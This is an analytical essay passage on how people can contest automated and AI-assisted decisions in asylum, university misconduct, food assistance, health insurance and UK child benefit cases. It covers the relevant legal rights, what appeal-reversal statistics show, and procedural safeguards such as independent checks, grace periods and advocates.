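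No public evidence yet links a faulty AI summary to a wrongly refused asylum claim. A refused claimant might notice that the official's reasons conflict with her transcript, but she couldn't tell whether the official had misread the transcript or relied on a bad summary. A legal opinion for Open Rights Group concluded that not letting claimants correct the summaries could breach data-protection law. The borders inspectorate is choosing what to inspect next year and has asked Open Rights Group for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says its tools only assist trained caseworkers and make no decisions.

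### Generative epistemic injustice

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend Fricker's theory to systems that produce text and images. They distinguish four kinds of injustice:

- *Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model repeats prejudices from its training data. ChatGPT, for example, repeated a false claim that grieving families from the Parkland school shooting were paid actors.
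- *Manipulative testimonial injustice* occurs when people deliberately use AI to discredit others, as when users of an online forum made racist images.
- *Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a model misrepresents experiences because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret them. An image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American smile.
- *Access injustice* occurs when people get worse information because of who they are. An earlier ChatGPT model gave lower death tolls for Israeli airstrikes in Hebrew than in Arabic.

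The first kind is the most relevant to objectors. Kay and colleagues argue that testimonial injustice involving an algorithm requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility and believe its account over that of the person it discredits. This describes a doctor who trusts a false note over the patient. However, an invented aspirin allergy doesn't express a prejudice, so that kind of mistake fits their definition poorly. Unequal transcription fits better. If software gets more of Black patients' words wrong and doctors trust every note equally, Black patients will have to contradict their records more often and will lose more credibility by doing so.

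Hermeneutical ignorance could affect an asylum claimant if a model misread an unfamiliar way of describing torture, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Access injustice mainly concerns people who ask a model for information. None of the paper's examples of generative AI involves a person disputing an institution's record about herself, so applying the four kinds of injustice to people who do is largely an inference.

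Kay and colleagues' concept of manipulative injustice includes dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, as when a congressional candidate claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. A university that wrongly accuses a student of using AI makes a similar mistake by attributing her own words to a machine, though usually without malice.

### Students accused of using AI

Universities have often based such accusations on an AI detector from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many already used. The detector is a classifier, not a language model that writes text. It classifies passages as probably written by AI or by a person, then highlights the suspect ones and gives a percentage.

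*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents according to which Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says that investigators dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case that rested on an AI detector's report alone. But emails and documents seen by the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, suggest that the university regularly relied on nothing more than the detector's report.

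A nursing student, Madeleine, spent six months clearing her name. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one. A paramedic student submitted dozens of pages of evidence after the detector flagged 84 per cent of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked the university for more evidence, it sent back the same essay without the highlighting.

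The university also asked students for handwritten notes, typed notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has ended. Missing handwritten notes are weak evidence of cheating because many honest students never write notes by hand. A search history can't rule out AI use on another device. Successive saved drafts would be better evidence, although a student could fake those too by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay. Unlike Ruth, whose employer can confirm what she earned, a student who wrote her essay alone may have no one to confirm that she wrote it.

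Students also had trouble finding out what they were accused of. When Australian Catholic University (2023) introduced the detector, it told staff that they could see the percentage but students could not.

A score of 84 per cent means that the detector attributes 84 per cent of the text to AI, not that there is an 84 per cent chance the student cheated. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that the tool flags text only if its scores reach a 98 per cent confidence threshold. That doesn't mean 98 per cent of accused students are guilty, because, as with the fraud flags, the proportion also depends on how common AI-written essays are. Turnitin has said that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human-written documents. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 per cent and the detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays.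 If 10 per cent of essays are AI-written, about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If only 2 per cent are, nearly four in ten are innocent.

Some detectors have done much worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them, not including Turnitin's, on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

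Turnitin's figures for AI use don't show how many students cheat. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) reports the company's finding that 53.6 per cent of Australian submissions in its system involved some AI. If that figure comes from the detector, it includes the detector's mistakes. It may also include uses that lecturers allowed.

Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Curtin University announced in its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would switch the feature off from January 2026. The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider other evidence before they report misconduct. Its student advocates told the student magazine Farrago that training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters, but that many of the early allegations had rested on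 the detector's score alone.

### AI checks on food-assistance cases

Several American states now use AI to look for mistakes in applications and payments under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes these systems in late 2026. Michigan's system combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before approval. It reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in possible payment errors. Nevada's system gives possible errors a risk score to help staff prioritise cases. West Virginia has bought the same software as Nevada and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida has approved $4 million for a machine-learning system.

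Michigan has not disclosed how often its system flags a correct case. Nevada says its software has not led to wrongful denials or delays, and officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say staff still make the decisions. But those staff will work under financial pressure, because a new federal law will make most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

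That rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, which the government measures separately. Suppose software flags 100 applications, and 20 of them would lead to an overpayment. If officials refuse all 100, they prevent 20 errors that the rate would have counted. They also deny food assistance to 80 eligible households, but the rate doesn't include those mistakes.

A flagged household may see only a request for more documents. Under federal rules, the state must allow at least ten days to provide them, and must help a household that cooperates but can't get them. If the state then refuses, cuts or stops SNAP benefits, the household has 90 days to ask for a hearing and can examine the evidence in its file beforehand. Current recipients can usually keep their benefits until the hearing decision if they ask before the cut takes effect, but may have to repay them if they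 lose. The rules don't require the state to mention that software raised the question, so a household may send another payslip without learning which inconsistency it needs to explain.

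## Rights to reasons, human review and appeal

An American household that loses food assistance can demand a hearing, no matter what first made officials suspicious. Elsewhere, a person who objects to an AI output may have a right only to an explanation, or may have no right to a review because a staff member approved the output. The table lists the main general laws as they stood in early December 2026.

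| Law | When it applies | Who must act | What it says about the person's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution (due process) | A government takes away a benefit or job that someone has a legal right to | The government agency | An impartial official must hear it, sometimes only after payments stop |
| California's law on health insurers | An insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | A licensed doctor or other qualified professional | It counts mainly as the treating doctor reports it |
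| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | The institution responsible for the decision | In most private-sector cases, she can give her view and contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An institution uses a high-risk AI system to make a serious decision, even if a human has the last word | The deploying institution | Nothing, because the article requires an explanation and not a review |
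| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Software makes a serious decision without meaningful human involvement | The institution responsible for the decision | She can make representations and contest the decision |
| Australian tribunal review | A statute allows appeals against this kind of decision | An independent tribunal | The tribunal considers it afresh, under the same rules as the first official |

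### Hearings in the United States

In the 1960s, New York City let welfare recipients write to a senior official before it stopped their payments, but they could not speak to whoever made the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that due process required the city to give its reasons before stopping payments, and to let recipients speak and question hostile witnesses in front of an impartial decision-maker. The Court said that many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, and that where someone's honesty is in dispute, "written submissions are a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision".

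The Court was less generous six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits after officials read his questionnaire and medical reports. He could have a hearing afterwards, but he wanted one first. The Court decided against him after weighing three factors, which American courts still use:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
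- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

Judges don't turn these into a sum, but a simplified version shows how they fit together. An extra safeguard is worth requiring if

(fall in the chance of a mistake) × (harm of a mistake) > cost of the safeguard

Suppose telephoning employers costs 40 per case and cuts the chance of a false debt from 30 to 5 per cent among claimants like Ruth. With a debt of 1,710, the call prevents an expected loss of 0.25 × 1,710, or about 428, more than ten times its cost. The harm would be greater than 1,710 if Ruth lost her home, and smaller if the office refunded her quickly.

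Eldridge lost partly because the Court thought disability decisions usually depend on doctors' reports, so the claimant's honesty matters less than it does in welfare cases. That assumption is doubtful for conditions such as chronic pain, where the report may contain little except what the patient told the doctor. But the test can help people who object to software, because it lets a court examine how often the whole system makes mistakes, as the judge did with Idaho's care budgets.

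The Constitution restrains governments, not private insurers, so several states have passed laws about insurers' use of AI. Since January 2025, California has allowed insurers to use software to review requests for care, but only a qualified professional can refuse one as medically unnecessary. The software must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances and cannot rely only on data about other people. Later that year, Texas went further and banned automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally.

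California's law refers to the patient's circumstances "as presented by the requesting provider", usually her doctor. Her account of her pain therefore reaches the insurer only if somebody wrote it down correctly. If an AI scribe wrongly recorded that she denied having swollen knees, even a conscientious human reviewer will read that mistake. These state laws also leave out many people, because federal law governs Medicare's private plans and the plans that large employers fund themselves.

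### Article 22 and two European rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids institutions from making serious decisions about people by software alone. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the institution must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the third, the GDPR requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. Benefits offices normally act under such laws, so a claimant may have fewer guaranteed rights against the state than a customer has against a bank.

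The word "solely" in the article also lets institutions argue that it doesn't apply because a person made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, a rejected borrower could have been left without an explanation, because the bank might not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made. The court didn't specify exactly how much reliance is enough, so an objector may still need evidence of how staff use a score.

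A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian telephone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. A complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. That would have helped Ruth, because the benefits office could have told her, "With one pay report instead of two, you would owe nothing." If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

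Both rulings make it easier to find out what to dispute. Neither tells the reviewer how much weight to give the person's reply.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies even when a human makes the decision, as long as the institution relied on a high-risk AI system in a field such as employment, education or public benefits. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

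It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 86 unchanged, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. A rejected job applicant could argue that the AI Act already lists recruitment software among the high-risk uses, but the employer could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

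The AI Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment system indefinitely without owing rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. The European Union also lets suppliers keep selling copies of a model that was on the market before the new date.

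The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the program that counted Ruth's wages twice or Robodebt's averaging. The GDPR does not exclude such software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's Article 22 to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. That proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not amend the GDPR. The EU has stronger rules for platform workers, but they don't apply to anyone else.

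### Britain's new rules and Australia's promised ones

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change does not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The main remaining ban covers significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The law firm Littler expects the new rules to make automation much easier for employers in Britain than in the EU.

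Institutions must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. These safeguards should apply when an official approves every output without being able to change it, because that approval probably wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement. They don't help an asylum claimant whose caseworker reads a misleading AI summary and then makes their own decision.

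Britain's previous rules for automated decisions authorised by law required institutions to consider any relevant information the person supplied. The new articles don't repeat this requirement, though a review that ignored that information would hardly let the person contest the decision. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance on 31 March. People also have a new way to complain about how institutions use their data, available from 19 June 2026 according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

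In Australia, the Robodebt inquiry recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions. The government accepted the recommendation in 2023 and consulted on it a year later, but objectors still depend on older rights to written reasons and appeals. The tribunal that replaced the one that heard Robodebt cases can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence, but it must apply the same law as the first official. It could correct a wrong answer in an aged-care assessment, but it probably couldn't give a woman with motor neurone disease more than the algorithm allows.

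From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require many organisations to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. This may help people discover that software was involved, which some Robodebt recipients struggled to do. People won't learn from these policies why the software reached a particular result about them.

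### What reversal rates can and can't show

Medicare's private plans, called Medicare Advantage, provide the largest body of evidence on whether appeals work. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before they can get certain kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a study by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed. The figures cover decisions made with and without software.

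It is tempting to conclude that about 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong. But if u is the unknown share of wrong refusals among those nobody appealed, and we assume that every appeal reached the right answer, the overall share of wrong refusals is

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u = 9.3% + 0.885 × u

This could be anything from 9 to 98 per cent, depending on how much more likely people are to appeal when the insurer is wrong. Each row of the following table would produce the appeal and reversal rates that KFF reports.

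| Share of all refusals that are wrong | Share of wrong refusals that people appeal | Share of correct refusals that people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 71% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% | 4% |
| 81% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

In the first row, most people know when the insurer has made a mistake and appeal, while in the last row people appeal at random. We can't distinguish these situations from the published rates, so somebody has to examine refusals that nobody appealed.

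The federal health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, reviewed a random sample of insurers' refusals from one week in June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that experts and doctors found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Refusals that were both wrong and reversed within three months made up only 3 per cent of the total, so insurers corrected less than a quarter of these mistakes in that time. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed, but left most of the others in place.

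The 13 per cent figure is also an imperfect measure of the error rate, because the inspectors could judge only the documents that insurers supplied, and Medicare's managers might have considered some of the insurers' extra requirements legitimate. But it suggests that most refusals were correct under Medicare's rules, even though insurers reverse most of the refusals that people appeal.

Missing paperwork may explain part of the difference. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that insurers reversed at least 6 per cent of all refusals on appeal, twice the 3 per cent that the inspectors found to be both wrong and reversed. The two sources cover different periods and insurers, so the comparison is rough. Some insurers probably refused requests because a document was missing, then approved them once the doctor sent it. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court was wary of reversal rates partly because people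 could submit new evidence when they appealed. The two sides in that case had put the rate for the same disability programme at anything from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent.

A low reversal rate can also be misleading, because it may mean that reviewers are less willing to admit mistakes. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but only 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds, which may lead insurers to consider appeals more carefully.

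In June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of refusals to admit someone to a skilled nursing facility, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, says this reversal rate raises concerns about the refusals nobody appealed. naviHealth, which produces the nH Predict forecasts, handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves. When people appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97 per cent of them. The report's summary doesn't say whether forecasts or other software influenced these decisions.

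Even a 95 per cent reversal rate doesn't show how many of the patients who didn't appeal should have been admitted. But a first review that is overturned almost every time someone appeals is weak evidence that a patient can manage without nursing care. The insurer also has little financial reason to improve that review if 82 per cent of refusals stand because nobody appeals. For admission to inpatient rehabilitation, insurers' reversal rates ranged from 14 to 86 per cent, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Differences between patients may explain some of that range, but a patient's chance of success could also depend on which company reviews the appeal.

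### What an appeal cost Marie Noon

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medicines a day. After losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid in August 2025. *'I just wanted to give up'*, an NPR report (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026), describes the months she spent trying to get coverage.

The state refused her in September. Its notice gave the wrong income and listed her as not disabled, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a fuller version of the same investigation. She qualified through a programme for disabled people who work, which should count only half of their earnings. To use invented figures, if the limit were $3,000 a month, a disabled woman earning $4,000 would qualify because only $2,000 would count. If the computer failed to register her disability,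 it would count the full $4,000 and refuse her. She could truthfully confirm her earnings without discovering the mistake.

When Noon telephoned, state workers knew nothing about the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicine while she appealed, and never knew whether a prescription would cost $50 or $500. Her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down. Anastassia Kolosova, a disability rights lawyer, helped her overturn the refusal, and the state approved her in January.

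Noon had advantages that many claimants lack. She understood money and computers, could pay for at least some of her medicine, and had found a specialist lawyer, yet she several times wanted to give up. Earlier in her illness, she had been unable to work for eight years and had spent weeks at a time in hospital. She would have needed Medicaid even more then and been much less able to fight for it.

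Kolosova blames a computer error. She says the state already had the information it needed to recognise Noon's disability. Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the eligibility system, says it has found no fault causing routine refusals of disabled people, and the state says it is unaware of any widespread problem. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon's case. The published accounts don't mention machine learning.

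Others besides Noon have needed expert help to correct this sort of mistake. In Florida, lawyers have often restored people's Medicaid by writing directly to the state agency's chief lawyer, a route that KFF Health News says most residents don't know about. In Tennessee, claimants sued over another Deloitte-built system, and in 2024 federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had violated the Constitution. He wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it.

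Michigan has changed its system in response to a different complaint. In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health providers told officials that disabled people were losing full Medicaid coverage and ending up in a plan that covered only family planning and sexual health. By January 2025, the state had changed the software to check every other kind of coverage before approving that plan, although the state told KFF Health News that the change was "not to correct system errors". Unlike Noon, who could describe only her own refusal, the lobbyist could describe a pattern. Kolosova now hears of two or three refusals like Noon's each month, but she has been unable to get a meeting with state officials to find out what causes them.

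## Procedures that would give an objection its proper weight

If Michigan's officials met Kolosova, they might believe her and still have no way to find the fault. Philosophers disagree about whether better listening or better procedures is the more important remedy.

### Fairer listeners or fairer institutions

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer with this virtue notices when prejudice may have lowered her opinion of a speaker, and raises it to compensate. With practice, this becomes a habit. An official who caught herself assuming that cleaners hide second jobs would give Ruth's denial the same weight as an accountant's.

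Elizabeth Anderson, in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), replies that a group can lose credibility unfairly even if no individual hearer behaves badly. Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* (2012) lists the three causes she discusses. Some groups have less access to education and other things that make people seem credible. People tend to favour their own group. People who spend a lot of time together come to see the world alike, which Anderson calls shared reality bias. Officials who talk mostly to one another could all come to trust the tax record too much without noticing anything to correct. Anderson therefore wants rules and social arrangements that "enable individual virtue to work".

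Her main proposal is to integrate segregated groups. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* accepts that institutions have to change but disputes that integration will solve the problem. A benefits office can't integrate a society, though it can decide what its staff must check before they stop someone's money. Gray also thinks more virtuous practice will not easily fix government AI systems. She is most persuasive about obviation, because a fair-minded listener can't help someone who has no chance to speak during the process.

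People may also be unable to acquire the virtue at all. Sherman's *There's No Justice* questions whether such a stable disposition exists and argues that aiming for it gives people poor guidance. Someone who reconsiders her opinion of a speaker will probably conclude that she was right the first time, since, as Sherman puts it, "your own present judgments will always seem correct to you".

The best defence of Fricker is Madva's *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue* (2019). Madva thinks people can get better at judging credibility, just as basketball players can improve their free throws with practice even though nobody makes every shot. People can improve because they often find out later that someone they doubted was right. He also asks how unjust institutions would change unless many of the people who go along with them first reconsidered their own judgements. Fricker has written that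 virtuous individuals are "only part of the story", so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

Officials lack the feedback a free-throw shooter gets from seeing the ball miss. An official who wrongly rejects Ruth's objection sees Ruth pay, and may take this as a sign that the debt was real. The official can't learn from the mistake unless the office investigates some closed cases and shares the results. Procedures also depend on the people who carry them out, and Christman warns that reforms fail when those people don't share the aims. For example, an office could order its staff to explain every rejected objection and get the same pasted sentence each time.

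### Checking independent evidence first

The best before-and-after figures come from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which stopped child benefit for parents who had flown home through Dublin. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares three versions of the record-matching programme HMRC used.

In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office searched airline data for claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll records for signs that these people were still working in Britain, and took no action against those who were. HMRC suspended the others' payments while it made enquiries. When it expanded the programme in August 2025, it dropped this early payroll check and began using travel data from the past five years instead of one.

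| Of every 1,000 people whom the travel data flagged | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the early payroll check, with no break in payments | 120 | 0 |
| Suspended, then found ineligible | 540 | 390 |
| Suspended, then found eligible | 340 | 610 |

So 270 more eligible families per 1,000 lost their payments, at least for a while. The payroll check would have spared 120 of them if it had cleared the same share of people as in the pilot, and it might have spared many more. HMRC brought back a simpler version that autumn, and says it had automatically restored payments to about 40 per cent of eligible claimants by mid-November. If that means 40 per cent of everyone HMRC eventually found eligible, the check cleared about 240 people per 1,000, which is most of the 270.

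The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC has another explanation for the difference. During the rollout, it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, so some of the 610 may have been ineligible people who passed the check by telephone.

The check requires skilled staff. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance officers but ended up with temporary workers, and thought the payroll records were too complicated for them. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that staff need some judgement to tell from these records whether a job is genuine. But HMRC could probably have afforded to wait for experienced officers. It expected the programme to save £366 million over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent, which implies a budget of about £26 million.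 The government usually asks for savings of at least £3 for every £1, so HMRC could have spent £122 million and still met that minimum.

Payroll records also help only people with jobs. A mother at home with a baby may never appear in them, even if she has lived in Britain for years. An office that relies on only one kind of independent evidence will clear some honest claimants quickly and leave the rest to prove their case without that help.

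HMRC had already tested the safeguard, but lost it because nobody senior was responsible for keeping it. Operational staff dropped the check without formally assessing the risks, and neither the government board that had approved the wider programme nor the Home Office required HMRC to report such changes. This supports Anderson, since honest parents lost money without any official having to think badly of them. But Madva wants virtuous people to pay attention to institutions as well as speakers, and a manager who did so would have asked how dropping the check would affect parents who were still in Britain.

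### Paying people while a dispute is open

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Robodebt inquiry recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on taking recipients to court over debts, which would protect honest people who have lost their old payslips.

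HMRC has put a similar idea into practice. Since it relaunched the programme in March 2026, families have had a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments. The cost is easy to estimate. Child benefit averages about £160 a month per family (£13.3 billion a year divided among 6.9 million families). John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the 2025 rollout had identified about 9,300 ineligible claimants and 14,400 eligible ones. An extra month would have cost

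9,300 × £160 = about £1.5 million

even if HMRC never recovered any of it. That is 2.5 per cent of the £60 million it says the rollout saved. Suspending the eligible families for a month withheld about £2.3 million from people who were entitled to it.

Compensation has done little to make up for this. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. When asked about claimants' experience, HMRC cites the low level of complaints and compensation. But parents had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and many may not have thought it worth filling in more forms. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it had taken on average to restore payments.

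A month's grace would be riskier for new claims that may involve a stolen identity, as in Michigan.

### Letting staff disagree, and letting them listen first

An override helps when an official believes the person but can't act on that belief, as in Australian aged care. If officials also have to write down their reasons for overriding the output, an auditor can later check whether they were right. The office should also ask for reasons when an official follows the output despite an objection, because otherwise following it is easier than overriding it.

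HMRC gave its staff something like this power when it let them accept a parent's word by telephone. The number of families it had confirmed as eligible rose from 2,500 in October 2025 to 10,800 in November. The payroll check probably accounts for about 5,800 of the 10,800, so staff cleared about 5,000 in other ways. These figures show that staff could settle cases quickly once they were allowed to, but not how often their decisions were right.

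Overrides work better if the official's opinion of the person is her own. Suppose she knows about the fraud flag from the earlier example, which makes fraud 27 per cent likely, and then hears the claimant hesitate on the telephone. Honest and guilty people hesitate equally often, so this should change nothing. But because of the flag, she takes the hesitation as a sign of guilt and triples the odds:

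180 × 3 to 490 = 540 to 490, or 52%

She has counted the flag twice. She would avoid this by hearing the claimant's account first and writing down how plausible she found it before looking at the flag.

Keeping the AI output from the official who hears an objection is difficult, because the objection is a reply to that output. Ruth can't give her side until someone asks her about the two pay reports. The official could know the disputed fact, that two companies reported her pay from April to June, without seeing the calculated debt or any fraud score. An office might need one person to prepare the question and another to hear the answer, which would make each case more expensive.

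Doctors in the dermatology experiment also gave their own answers before seeing the model's, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. No group saw the model's answer first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order helped. But it suggests that hearing the person first won't be enough if an official can quietly change her mind afterwards.

### Looking for the same fault in many objections

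HMRC sent enquiries to 826 families in Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed that 744 of them, or 90 per cent, were eligible, compared with about 60 per cent elsewhere. An office that sorted its results by region could have spotted this early. If 18 of the first 20 families it investigated in Northern Ireland had been eligible, the chance of finding at least that many at a 60 per cent rate would be only about 1 in 280. An office that compares hundreds of groups will sometimes see a result like this by chance, so somebody would still have to look for a cause, which in this case was the land border.

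Journalists did some of this work for HMRC. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes how its articles and the Guardian's exposed the faulty travel data, including airline bookings that nobody had used. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks after problems began to emerge, and now leaves out Northern Irish families whose recorded trip was to the Republic of Ireland.

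Searching for common faults can also help people who never object. If the office finds that a care home's change of payroll companies doubled Ruth's reported pay, it can correct her colleagues' records without waiting for them to call. The Robodebt inquiry recommended that Services Australia alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raised important legal questions, that the new tribunal publish significant first-level decisions, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. These measures would have made it much harder for the department to lose the same argument repeatedly without telling anyone, but the recommendations are not evidence of what happens when an agency follows them.

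Publishing error rates would let outsiders look for patterns too, but a rate can mislead people if it comes too early. These are the figures for the 2025 rollout in Marks's letter:

| Month | Cases closed so far | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

In December, a critic could have said that 92 per cent of the accusations were false. Two months later the figure was 59 per cent, probably because eligible families cleared themselves sooner and HMRC decided many of the other cases only in the new year. The letter doesn't include the number of "ineligible" people who had never replied. The ineligible total then fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as people sent more evidence and asked HMRC to reconsider.

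The same caution applies to HMRC's most favourable figure. Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed since the relaunch involved ineligible claimants, up from 39 per cent. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 new cases by late July, and those may not be typical. An office should publish results for each batch of cases, along with the number still open and the number it decided because nobody replied. It should also say whom it is counting, because the published figures for HMRC differ. Dunton writes that HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants, The Detail puts the number of families at more than 17,000, and Marks gives a figure of 14,400.

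### Someone to speak for the claimant

In the 2025 rollout, parents who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. HMRC had expected honest families to face only a small administrative burden. It has since simplified its forms, which costs less than giving everyone a lawyer but doesn't help someone who can't work out what went wrong.

An advocate knows which records to ask for, and after a few dozen cases may recognise a fault that no single client could see. The Robodebt inquiry suggested that the government consider a national telephone line for advocates and take account of legal centres' public role when deciding their funding. It also recommended that Services Australia record on a person's file anything that makes it hard for them to deal with an investigation, so that staff know who may need help before a deadline passes.

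Advocates cost money, and their success rates can overstate how much they help. A lawyer who can take only ten clients will tend to choose people with strong cases, who might have won alone. A benefits office could measure how much advocates help by offering one to a random half of the people who object and comparing how many false debts it cancels in each half. It would also need to check afterwards which debts were false, since a good advocate may sometimes win for a client who owes the money.

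### Ruth's debt under the old and new procedures

Suppose the benefits office adopts all these changes. The program flags Ruth's two pay reports, and an official calls the care home. Nobody answers, so the office has to ask Ruth.

| Stage | Old procedure | Changed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The notice | It demands 1,710 by a certain date | It names both payroll companies and the months, and asks whether she had one job or two |
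| Ruth's reply | She says she has one job and offers payslips that can't rule out another | She says the care home changed payroll companies that spring, and an advice worker helps her put this in writing |
| The official | She sees a debt on the screen and can't cancel it | She writes down what Ruth says before she sees the calculated debt, then telephones the care home again |
| The decision | The debt stands, because the reviewer uses the same tax record | The care home confirms the change, and the official cancels the debt and records why |
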